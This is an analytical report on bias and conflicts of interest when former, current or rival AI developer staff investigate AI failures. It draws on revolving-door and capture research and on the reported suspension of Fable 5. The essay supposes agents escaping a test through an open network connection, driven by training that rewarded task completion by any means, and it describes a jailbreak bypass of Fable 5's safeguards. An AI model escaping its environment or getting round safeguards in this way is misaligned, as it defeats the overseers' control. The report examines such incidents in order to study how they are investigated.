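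US patent examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and some later join the law firms that submit applications. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found evidence that examiners were more lenient toward their future employers than toward other firms, after allowing for differences between firms.

Suppose an examiner approves 80% of her future employer's applications and 70% of everyone else's, while her colleagues approve 70% of both groups. If the firm's applications were better, her colleagues would have approved more of them too, so quality does not explain the extra ten percentage points.

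Tabakovic and Wollmann found that examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also more lenient towards other firms that might plausibly have hired them, and the extra patents tended to be of lower quality. A government tester who wanted to work at A could likewise be biased long before any job negotiation triggered section 208. But examiners make many routine decisions that get little attention, while a two-week AI investigation might produce one conclusion that the whole industry reads. That scrutiny could make the tester more careful, provided someone else could check her work.

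Credit analysts showed a similar pattern. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia studied analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated. Compared with other agencies' ratings of the same companies, these analysts' ratings became more generous shortly before they moved. Ana would know from the first day of a two-week posting when she was going back, so the whole posting would fall within such a period. Credit analysts work for private agencies, though, so the study does not show how people behave when they have a public duty.

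Ed deHaan and colleagues found more support for the theory of toughness in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). They followed lawyers who handled the SEC's civil cases over misleading accounts and measured how hard the SEC had pursued each case, for example by whether it had named the chief executive as a defendant. Enforcement was generally tougher when the lawyer later left for a private law firm. They also found some evidence of softer enforcement by lawyers who joined firms that defended clients against the SEC, and by lawyers based in Washington.

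A law firm may want to hire a lawyer who has beaten it in court, because she could win cases for its clients. An AI developer has less reason to hire an investigator who blamed its training methods for a disaster, even if it respects her skill. An investigator who hoped to work for an independent auditor would have a stronger incentive to be thorough. The effect of job prospects on AI investigators may therefore depend on how many good employers there are besides the developers.

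In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi studied the careers of American bank regulators and found that people moved more often between regulators and private employers, in both directions, when enforcement was strict. This fits better with the idea that banks need people who understand the rules, especially when breaking them is likely to be costly, than with the idea that banks hire regulators mainly to reward leniency. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi note that regulators might then benefit from making the rules complicated.

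A surge expert could hardly reshape a rulebook in two weeks, so the incentive to do so matters little here. But she could learn how the government investigates AI failures, and a developer would value that knowledge immediately. The study tracked career moves, not decisions about individual banks, so it cannot rule out that some regulators did favours for future employers.

None of the four studies examined people on loan who already had a job to return to. Ana has more to lose than an official who only hopes for an offer, and A would find it easier to punish her. She would therefore probably feel more pressure than the patent examiners did, but nobody has measured this. The researchers could detect bias only by comparing many decisions, but Ana would produce a single diagnosis, and officials would have nothing to compare it with unless another team examined the same evidence.

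A long ban on working for developers might reduce the pressure on permanent staff, but it would put off recruits, and Ana could not accept it without giving up her job. A narrower condition would let her return to A but keep her away from its response to the incident, including its legal defence and its talks with the government. If A had other engineers who understood the model, it could accept this fairly easily.

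## How having built a system shapes judgement of its failure

Ben, the former employee with no shares in A, passes every legal test described so far, but he may still have conflicts that a financial disclosure form would not reveal. Suppose he helped design A's training method, and A used a later version of it on the model that failed. If the method caused the failure, he is partly at fault. He also learned most of what he knows about diagnosing models from the people he would now be investigating.

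### Cultural and cognitive capture

Cultural capture is bias towards an industry that comes from shared identity, status and relationships instead of money. The law professor James Kwak, in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), used the idea to help explain why American regulators so often sided with banks before the crash of 2008. He described three mechanisms:

- **Identity.** Officials more readily accept the views of people they see as members of their own group. Ben might still say "we" when he talks about A's engineers. He might accept their reading of a log after one conversation but ask a victim's security staff for proof.
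- **Status.** Officials defer to people they regard as more successful or more brilliant. A government tester might assume that A's famous chief scientist is right about the cause, even if the scientist has not read the logs.
- **Relationships.** Officials avoid hurting people they know and expect to meet again. Ben might soften a sentence about a careless safety review because he used to have lunch with the woman who ran it.

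Kwak describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by staff from a new consumer protection agency. A bank executive introduced himself to someone he thought was one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but actually worked for the bank's main regulator, which kept staff on the premises.

AI developers are beginning to host outsiders in a similar way. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, report that Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in their laboratories, with employee-like privileges. The paper warns that such arrangements could lead to capture by the industry or an ideology. An evaluator who spent a year among A's engineers would know its systems far better than most outsiders, but might also come to feel like a colleague.

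Kwak expects cultural capture to be strongest when officials resemble the industry's staff, know many of them socially, admire the industry's purpose and status, and face technical questions without clear answers. Frontier AI probably meets these conditions at least as well as banking did.

Cognitive capture occurs when an official sees a problem only in the industry's terms. The economist Willem Buiter, whom Kwak quotes, described officials "internalising, as if by osmosis" the industry's aims and its view of reality. Cognitive capture overlaps with cultural capture, but it affects what an official thinks the question is, whereas cultural capture mainly affects whom she believes. She could be cognitively captured without ever meeting anyone from A if she had learned the subject from A's publications.

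Suppose A's agents escaped from a test through a network connection that an engineer had left open. A's staff would naturally call this a misconfiguration, and closing the connection would block that route. But the open connection explains how the agents got out, not why they tried. If A had rewarded earlier versions for finishing tasks by any available means, that training may have caused the attempt, and the next agents may look for another way out. An investigator who thought of the incident only as a misconfiguration would close the connection without examining the training.

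It is hard to prove that either kind of capture affected a particular decision, because an official who agrees with A may simply have heard a good argument. Kwak (2016) "completely" conceded this problem in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*. Experimenters can partly avoid it by giving people the same evidence and changing only which side those people are on.

### Commitment to past decisions

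Ben's own work could bias him even if he disliked everyone at A. Psychologists call the tendency to keep backing a decision because one made it "escalation of commitment". In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, some business students chose which of a company's two divisions to favour with research money, while others inherited that choice from a fictional predecessor. The students then learned how the divisions had performed and divided another $20 million between them. When the favoured division had done badly, students who had chosen it gave it about $13 million, while those who had inherited the choice gave it about $9 million.

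Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput later followed 132 Californian banks over nine years and found that banks tended to recognise more losses on bad loans after senior managers had left. One explanation is that new managers did not have to defend loans they had never approved. However, some banks may have changed managers because they had already decided to deal with the losses.

In an AI incident, this kind of commitment might affect which explanations Ben tests. He and his old colleagues may always have expected failures to come from malicious prompts, faulty permissions or broken tools. He could test all three competently, find nothing, and still miss a fault in the reward scheme because nobody had tested it.

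He could also interpret the evidence honestly and still reach a different conclusion from an outsider. Suppose Ben starts with a 10% belief that training caused the failure, while an outsider starts at 40%. Both then find a log entry that is four times as likely to appear if training was the cause as if it was not. Bayes' rule tells them to multiply their starting odds by four:

- Ben's odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of 31%.
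- The outsider's odds rise from 2:3 to 8:3, which is a probability of 73%.

Ben and the outsider would both read the log correctly, but Ben would report that training was probably not to blame, and the outsider would report that it probably was. Their disagreement comes from what Ben believed before he opened the log, so a reviewer who checked only his reasoning about it would find no mistake.

### Experts who knew which side had hired them

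Forensic psychologists often assess offenders for one side in a court case, though their professional codes require them to be objective. To test whether they were, Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and their colleagues recruited experienced practitioners, who received a two-day training workshop in exchange for agreeing to do some paid consulting, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

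In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues had 108 forensic experts score the same offenders' files for risk. They led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. The largest difference between the groups was 0.85 standard deviations, which would place the average prosecution expert above about 80% of the defence experts if scores were normally distributed.

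Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that on one of the two scoring tools, a 40-point checklist of psychopathic traits, the sides differed by about three points on average. In nearly a third of all possible pairs of opposing experts, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher. UVA Health pointed out that not every expert showed bias, but an agency hiring one expert in an emergency would not know whether that expert was biased.

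The gap was smaller on the other tool, which relies more on facts such as age and past convictions. This suggests that bias has less effect when experts have less room for judgement. An engineer diagnosing a new kind of AI failure has a lot of room for judgement, because there is no established scoring sheet for it.

The experiment does not imply that Ben would necessarily favour A. The government would be hiring him, and if ministers had already called A reckless, he might lean towards their view.

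Experts also choose whom to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Eighteen would take capital cases for the defence but not the prosecution, none would do the reverse, and 42 would take no capital cases. The 18 opposed the death penalty more strongly, on average, than those who would work for either side. AI experts might sort themselves similarly. If the alumni most eager to investigate A were those who had left because they distrusted it, a team of volunteers could be biased against the company.

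### Auditors, buyers and sellers

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five difficult accounting cases. They told half to imagine that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half to imagine that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%, after the researchers excluded nine people who withdrew their answers. The difference is modest, but the auditors were only imagining a client and had no money at stake.

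To find out whether people believe their own biased judgements, the researchers ran two further experiments with members of the public. In the first, 112 people worked in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. They all read the same information about a fictional company. After advising their clients, the advisers gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's value. They could earn a bonus for coming close to the estimate of a panel of professors, which was $14 million.

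On average, sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million, and buyers' advisers valued it at $9.8 million. Some advisers earned a fixed fee and others could earn more if their client did well, but the type of pay made no significant difference to the private estimates. Each pay group was small, however, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

The advisers knew they might be biased but greatly underestimated how much. Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In the second experiment with members of the public, a large gap remained even though every adviser received a fixed fee, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Letting advisers get to know their clients first did not significantly widen the gap.

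These results are a problem for rules that rely on Ben to report his own bias. If he had spent years defending A's training method to sceptics, he might sincerely say he could judge it fairly. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest can compromise professionals without their noticing. But the advisers in the experiments were amateurs who had just argued for one side, whereas Ben is an expert who has been away from A for 14 months.

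### Dutch supervisors who came from banks

Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I just cannot get you out of my head*, studied people whose position was closer to Ben's. They surveyed financial supervisors at the Dutch central bank and markets authority. About half of Dutch supervisors came from the financial industry. The survey measured how strongly respondents identified with that industry by asking, for example, whether criticism of it felt like a personal insult.

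Supervisors who had worked longer in finance identified with it slightly more. The correlation was 0.17, so time in the industry accounted for only about 3% of the variation in identification. Those who identified more with finance also rated their own work lower when they imagined how their boss would judge it. Supervisors with a strong professional identity as supervisors showed no such link.

Veltrop and de Haan do not establish their conclusion that supervisors from the industry are more lenient, because they asked whether supervisors completed their duties well, not how strictly those supervisors treated banks. They also collected anonymous answers at only one time, so they could not show that identification caused the lower ratings. The survey is better evidence that former industry staff differ widely. An agency should therefore not assume that Ben still thinks like an employee of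 A, although a few days on a crisis team would give him little time to develop a new professional identity.

### Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. The operator, TEPCO, claimed that nobody could have foreseen the disaster. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament rejected this in July 2012. Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012) quotes the commission as calling the accident "clearly 'man-made'". The commission also found that regulators and TEPCO's managers had deliberately postponed decisions or made ones that served their own interests.

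The commission described the relationship between TEPCO and its regulator, NISA, as "regulatory capture", according to *A manmade accident* in Nuclear Engineering International. A later review by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) quotes the earlier commission's finding that TEPCO "had a large influence on the government regulatory agencies".

One episode in the parliamentary report looks like cognitive capture. Regulators told plant operators that they need not plan for a long loss of all electrical power, because it was very unlikely. They then asked the operators to write the justification for leaving it out. A long loss of power destroyed the reactors in 2011. Habits of thought were not the only influence, since NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power and stronger defences would have cost TEPCO money.

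The dispute over the cause is even more relevant to an AI investigation. TEPCO blamed the tsunami. The commission said TEPCO had been too quick to rule out earthquake damage, which might have caused a small coolant leak in reactor 1. Such damage would have raised doubts about the safety of every nuclear plant in earthquake-prone Japan, including those with high sea walls. TEPCO therefore had an interest in the narrower explanation, just as A would have an interest in calling its failure a misconfiguration.

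TEPCO was probably right on this point. The regulator that replaced NISA concluded in 2014 that the tsunami had caused the loss of emergency power at reactor 1. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency found no sign that the shaking had damaged the plant's main safety features. A company may be right even when it has an obvious interest in its explanation, so investigators have to test the explanation rather than discount it.

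The commission's ten members included doctors, lawyers, a diplomat, a local resident, a chemist, a seismologist and a journalist. The journalist, Mitsuhiko Tanaka, was a former engineer who had helped build the pressure vessel of Fukushima's reactor 4. By his own account, he had helped hide a manufacturing defect in it and reported this to the government years later. Hitachi, which had a stake in the manufacturer, maintained that the vessel was safe. The seismologist, Katsuhiko Ishibashi, had warned since 1997 that an earthquake could cause a nuclear disaster. Their knowledge may have helped the commission notice a possibility that TEPCO had dismissed, but they may also have overrated it, since critics too can become committed to their earlier judgements.

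### The case for using the builders

Tanaka's history also supports the argument for using people like Ben. Someone who has built a system knows its weak points and the shortcuts its builders took, and can recognise an implausible excuse. If A said that logs had vanished during routine maintenance, an outsider might accept it, but Ben might remember that A never deleted such logs. Kwak accepts that close relationships between officials and companies can help them share useful information.

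Builders are often their company's sharpest critics. In January 1986 engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger, argued against launching it in cold weather because rubber seals in the boosters might fail. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart the next day, killing all seven people on board. One engineer, Roger Boisjoly, later gave investigators documents showing he had warned of the danger months earlier. Two of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, as described earlier, had worked on the company's investigation of its own agents.

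The disaster proved Boisjoly right, so his position differed from Ben's. William LeMessurier, the structural engineer of the Citicorp tower in New York, had to admit a fault in his own work. In 1978, after the tower opened, he worked out that strong diagonal winds could bring it down. He told the owners and the city, and welders reinforced the joints at night. He felt responsible, and he understood the structure well enough to design a repair quickly. But those involved did not tell the public how serious the danger had been, and it became widely known only in 1995.

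These cases show that builders can be honest about serious faults, but not how often they are, because builders who stay silent about a fault that nobody else finds do not become famous examples. A government should therefore look at Ben's own record. He might now be too ready to blame the training method if he objected to it while he was at A, or too ready to clear it if he defended it. The government would probably learn more about his likely bias from his old emails and design notes than from the date he left.

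### Procedures that might reduce the bias

An investigation team could write down its hypotheses, and the evidence that would count against each, before anyone opens the logs. At least one hypothesis should be awkward for Ben, such as a flaw in the training method he helped to design.

Medical trials provide some evidence that written commitments help. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Among those published before 2000, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit. After that, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other improvements may have contributed, but registration makes it much harder to pick the most favourable result afterwards.

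Writing down hypotheses may do less to stop people from overweighting evidence they like. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, tested a method designed for intelligence analysts. The analyst draws up a table with hypotheses along the top and evidence down the side, marks whether each item fits each hypothesis, and removes items that fit all of them equally well. She then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

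The 159 participants, psychologists and psychology students, assessed an ambiguous allegation of child sexual abuse. Some read that the defence had hired them, some that the alleged victim's lawyer had, and others that the court had. The three groups' ratings of the allegation's credibility did not differ significantly. But those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the allegation than those working for the victim's lawyer, and the structured method did not significantly reduce this gap. The gap was slightly larger among people who used the method, though this may have been chance.

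Otzipka and Volbert also review earlier experiments in which considering both sides or reading alternative scenarios mostly failed to reduce bias. Kwak cites a more encouraging experiment, in which people playing plaintiffs and defendants stopped favouring their own side after listing the weaknesses in their case. The evidence is mixed, but listing the weaknesses in his training method would take Ben an hour, so it is worth asking him to try.

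Blind analysis has better support. It hides information that could sway the analyst until she has settled on a method or a judgement. Physicists sometimes add a secret number to their data, finish designing the analysis, and only then remove the number to see the real result. In an AI incident, a colleague could give Ben records from several training runs without telling him which used his method, and ask him which produced unsafe behaviour.

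In a 2012 review of 21 medical trials, Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared assessors who knew which treatment patients had received with assessors who did not. Those who knew exaggerated the treatment's benefit by 36% on average, measured by the odds of a good outcome. Since both groups assessed the same trials, this is good evidence that hiding the information helps. It would be harder to hide from Ben which records are A's, because he might recognise their format, and a small team might have nobody free to disguise them.

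Kwak suggests appointing devil's advocates to argue against the prevailing view, but he does not test the idea. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested it in 2002 with groups making a business decision. Groups with a devil's advocate looked for more balanced information than groups whose members all agreed, and groups whose members really disagreed looked for more balanced information still. An agency should therefore try to find someone who actually suspects A's training, instead of asking one of Ben's admirers to argue that position.

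A mixed team would include people who had no part in building the system. However, teams tend to discuss what everyone already knows and neglect what only one member knows. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod found that groups were about eight times less likely to reach the right answer when the crucial facts were scattered among their members than when everyone had all the facts. If Ben dominated the conversation, Dev might never mention the odd test result that pointed to training. The team leader could ask each member to write down their findings before the meeting, and could hear from Ben last.

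None of these researchers studied an AI emergency, and nobody knows how much bias the procedures would remove from a diagnosis made in three days. An agency that hired Ben should therefore still have someone else choose which causes to test and write the conclusion. Before seeing the logs, Ben could write down what evidence would convince him that his method was at fault. If he could not think of any, he should not interpret the results.

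## Using a rival developer's staff

Chloe, the engineer at B, has no old friends at A to protect and did not help design A's training method. She deals with similar faults every week, so she could probably tell quite quickly whether A's explanation made sense, which few people in government or at nonprofits could do. But her employer competes with A for the same customers.

### What B would like her to find

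Chloe might be too harsh. If A's model stays off the market, some of A's customers will move to B, and many may not move back. Without inventing anything, she could describe an ordinary weakness as a grave one, or ask for another round of tests each time A proposed a fix.

Chloe might also be too lenient. Developers read the same research and hire from one another, so B's models may have the same flaw. If she reported that a common training method had caused the failure, officials would ask whether B used it too. Suppose B gains $20 million a week if officials suspend only A's model, but loses $100 million a week if they suspend B's as well. A harsh finding then benefits B, on average, only if the chance of B's own suspension is below one in six.

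B would do best if the fault turned out to be serious and limited to A. Chloe could therefore be right about how bad the failure was and still be biased about its cause. Putting her on a team with Ben would not necessarily fix this. Both might defend the training method, Ben because he helped design it and Chloe because B relies on it. Officials could easily mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

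Access to A's records creates a separate problem. Even if Chloe obeys the Trade Secrets Act and passes nothing to B, she can't forget what she has seen. If she read that A had spent six months on a method that failed, she could steer her own team away from it without mentioning A.

One thing may restrain her. There are only a few frontier developers, and A's engineers might one day examine B's failure.

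### Ties to one company and ties to several

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts to vote on new drugs, and many of these experts have worked for drug companies. Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) studied the votes of nearly 1,400 panel members between 1997 and 2011. Members with no financial ties voted in favour of the drug's maker about 52% of the time. The figure was about 63% for members with a tie only to that maker, and about 84% for those who sat on an advisory board for that maker alone. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors did not vote significantly differently from members with no ties.

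An expert who advises five companies may not depend much on any of them. But companies may choose advisers who already like their products, so the ties may not have caused the votes. The result for members with several ties was too uncertain to rule out a small bias.

Chloe gets her whole salary from B, unlike the members with several ties. A security consultant who has worked for A, B and three other developers would be more like those members, and a government should probably call such a consultant first if it can find one.

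In an earlier study of FDA panels, from 2006, Peter Lurie and colleagues looked at members' ties to competitors. Members with such ties were slightly more likely to vote for the drug under review, the opposite of what you would expect from simple rivalry. Perhaps people who work with drug companies tend to think well of drugs. Still, an occasional consulting fee is a much weaker tie than a job, so the study is of little use in predicting how Chloe would behave.

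### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced a frontier model off the market after a warning from a company that both invested in and competed with the model's developer. The dispute was about whether users could jailbreak a model, meaning get round its safeguards, and did not involve a model escaping.

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, went to a small group of trusted organisations. Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards meant to block dangerous uses of that skill. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI and private testers had helped attack the safeguards before launch, and that nobody had found a way to remove them all.

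Amazon's researchers found a narrower bypass within days. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that they told Anthropic promptly. Its account of what happened next relies on two people familiar with Amazon. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models.

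*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) relays a different version reported by Politico, whose source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback. Amazon said publicly that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details, which fits either version.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* says that five companies besides Amazon had found a way round the safeguards, but Anthropic understood that officials had received only one potential bypass. Neither news report names the five companies, so readers cannot tell which of them compete with Anthropic. It also matters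 whether the companies ran their own tests, because six separate discoveries would be far better evidence than a single discovery that five other companies called about.

Officials asked the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, to help review the problem rather than rely on Amazon's word alone, according to three people briefed on the talks and cited in WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). The NSA replied that users could indeed remove the safeguards, and the restrictions followed.

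But the NSA may already have made up its mind. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given an earlier Mythos model to a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China, and withdrew it when the officials objected. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* notes that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post, which the Post disclosed. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying the White House suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this suspicion in their talks about the bypass.

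According to a source at Anthropic, the government told the company at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June to take both models down within 90 minutes. Anthropic did not comply. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

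Senior Anthropic staff reached Washington by Sunday. According to WIRED, they included Logan Graham, who leads the team that looks for dangers in Anthropic's most advanced models, and Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher. Tom Brown, a co-founder, helped lead the company's side. The group met at the Commerce Department with CAISI researchers and the national cyber director's staff. The Anthropic staff took part openly as company employees, much as Ana would if officials questioned her as a witness.

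The first talks ended without agreement. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, though the NSA and the Pentagon still had to approve Fable 5, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. He could reimpose them if Anthropic broke its new commitments to the government, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

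Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company made the repair by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests.

The two sides still disagree on several points, including what CAISI thought of the safeguards. A US official gave Axios the government's version of the repairs, which was reported in *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

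| Question | The administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Yes. White House adviser David Sacks said chief executive Dario Amodei refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model | No. A source close to the company told FOX Business that it never refused a fix |
| How much warning did it get? | Officials spoke with the company for hours early on Friday, one of them told Axios | 90 minutes, with no details of the threat, according to a source at the company |
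| What did the bypass expose? | The full hacking abilities of Mythos, according to officials | Routine defensive work that weaker models can also do |
| What did CAISI conclude? | CAISI and the NSA found the first changes inadequate, the official told Axios | CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong" |

Both statements about CAISI could be true, since safeguards can be strong in general and still have a weakness that officials want fixed. But each statement comes from a party to the dispute, and CAISI's own test results would be much better evidence than either.

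### Whether Amazon's warning was right

Amazon found a bypass. Anthropic called it a "borderline case" and trained a classifier to stop it. It is harder to tell whether the bypass gave users anything dangerous.

Anthropic repeated the work on other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. Amazon's report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, which every model Anthropic tried could reproduce. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with the report and access to the models could check it.

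Anthropic gave the report to one outsider, Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had served on two government advisory bodies. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she called the order "misguided" and said that the behaviour Amazon described was ordinary defensive work. Administration officials dismissed her as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). That label does not answer her technical argument, although Anthropic did choose her to see the report.

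Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the restrictions. Its organiser, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute. He told Axios (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026) that Amazon's findings did not seem unique to Anthropic's models. But Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, which would mean the other signatories were relying on second-hand accounts. Many of them also use such models in their work and wanted Fable 5 back.

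Some critics suspected a political motive, because the administration was already fighting Anthropic over military uses of its models. Senator Mark Warner asked whether security concerns were really behind the decision, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Sacks denied any connection with the military dispute.

On the public evidence, Amazon's bypass was real but minor. Officials could still reasonably have worried that if researchers had found one bypass within days, others might find a more serious one, and Anthropic's retests do not rule that out. The public accounts give the NSA's conclusion but not its reasoning. A government lab could probably have repeated Amazon's tests on a few rival models in a day and learned whether the problem affected one model or all of them.

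### Amazon's three interests

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which investors had recently valued at $965 billion. A 1% fall in that valuation would cost Anthropic's owners, including Amazon, $9.65 billion on paper. Amazon also sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business, so it lost sales because of the suspension. But it trains its own models, called Nova, which compete with Anthropic's.

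The first two interests were probably worth much more than the third, so it seems unlikely that Amazon set out to damage Anthropic for profit. But it may have had other motives that are harder to value in money, such as gaining goodwill in Washington or not wanting to be the company that knew about a danger and said nothing. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected his remarks to lead to export controls.

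An official who took Jassy's call would have had no sensible way to adjust for Amazon's conflicting interests. She might have discounted the warning because Amazon was a competitor, or given it extra weight because Amazon was a major investor. Asking for the report and testing it would have been more useful. A bypass is unusually easy to verify because someone else can repeat the steps and see whether they work. Officials have no such test for a rival's opinion about why a model misbehaved.

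The case also suggests that rivals cannot count on gaining from a crackdown. Later that June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a few approved customers after a government request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States had already used industry experts to investigate a competitor. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022, brought together officials and private security specialists to study major intrusions. It investigated the 2023 intrusion in which Chinese government hackers got into Microsoft's Exchange Online email service and read the messages of senior US officials.

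The board's deputy chair, Heather Adkins, was a senior security engineer at Google, which competes with Microsoft. The board's chair told Lawfare that Adkins had recused herself for that reason, as had "a handful of other board members". Twelve members remained, and Dmitri Alperovitch took over as deputy chair for the review. He had co-founded CrowdStrike, a security company that also competes with Microsoft, but had left it in 2020.

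The April 2024 report called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024) quotes the relevant passages. That June, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised. He might have been less willing to do so if a Google executive had helped write the report.

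The board could accept these recusals because it had experts to spare. It also took about seven months. In the first week of an AI emergency, a government would have neither the spare experts nor the time, so the board is a better model for a later review than for the initial diagnosis.

In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in a memo about "eliminating the misuse of resources" (SecurityWeek, *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*). The dismissals cut short an inquiry into Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against US telecoms companies. That May, a group of senators asked for the board's return (Senator Warner's office, 2025). A deputy secretary had said the Department of Homeland Security would revive it "at the right time", but in September *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) still described it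 as "at a fork in the road".

The board had kept its members' companies out of its findings, but it had no protection against the government that appointed it. President Biden had created it by executive order. If Congress had set up the board and given its members fixed terms, they would have been harder to remove.

### Antitrust law

US antitrust law generally lets a company report a competitor to the government, even if it hopes to hurt that competitor. Since a 1961 case about railroads that lobbied against truckers, the Supreme Court has protected such petitions unless they are shams. Jassy's call therefore carried little antitrust risk.

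Cooperation between the companies themselves is riskier. Suppose engineers from B and two other developers met to examine A's model and agreed that none of their companies would release a similar one before autumn. They might sincerely be acting for safety, but they would also be competitors agreeing to hold back a product. They could also get into legal trouble if they shared launch dates or prices along with the logs. Having a government official present would not automatically make any of this legal.

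The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some antitrust protection when they share signs of a cyberattack, such as the addresses an attacker used. Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026) explains that the Act lapsed on 30 January 2026 and that President Trump signed an extension to 30 September a few days later. A lawyer at B would first have to check whether Congress had renewed it again. Even if the Act were in force, it would help B share traces of a runaway agent, but probably not study A's training data or agree on a suspension.

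Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers broader protection. It lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors for national defence. A company that acts within the agreement has a defence against antitrust and breach-of-contract suits. The Attorney General must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose, and officials must supervise the companies' meetings. Section 708 is permanent, unlike much of the Act.

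The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate medical supplies. It held a public meeting about the plan in May 2020, and the agreement took effect in August. An AI investigation could not wait that long, so developers would have to sign an agreement before anything went wrong.

The Justice Department can also tell companies by letter that it does not intend to challenge a particular plan. In March 2020 it promised to answer questions about Covid projects within seven days. That would be fast enough for some AI investigations, but such a letter does not stop a private company or a state from suing.

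### Testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that rivals can examine each other's models outside a crisis. In the summer of 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results that August. They turned off some of their usual safeguards for the tests.

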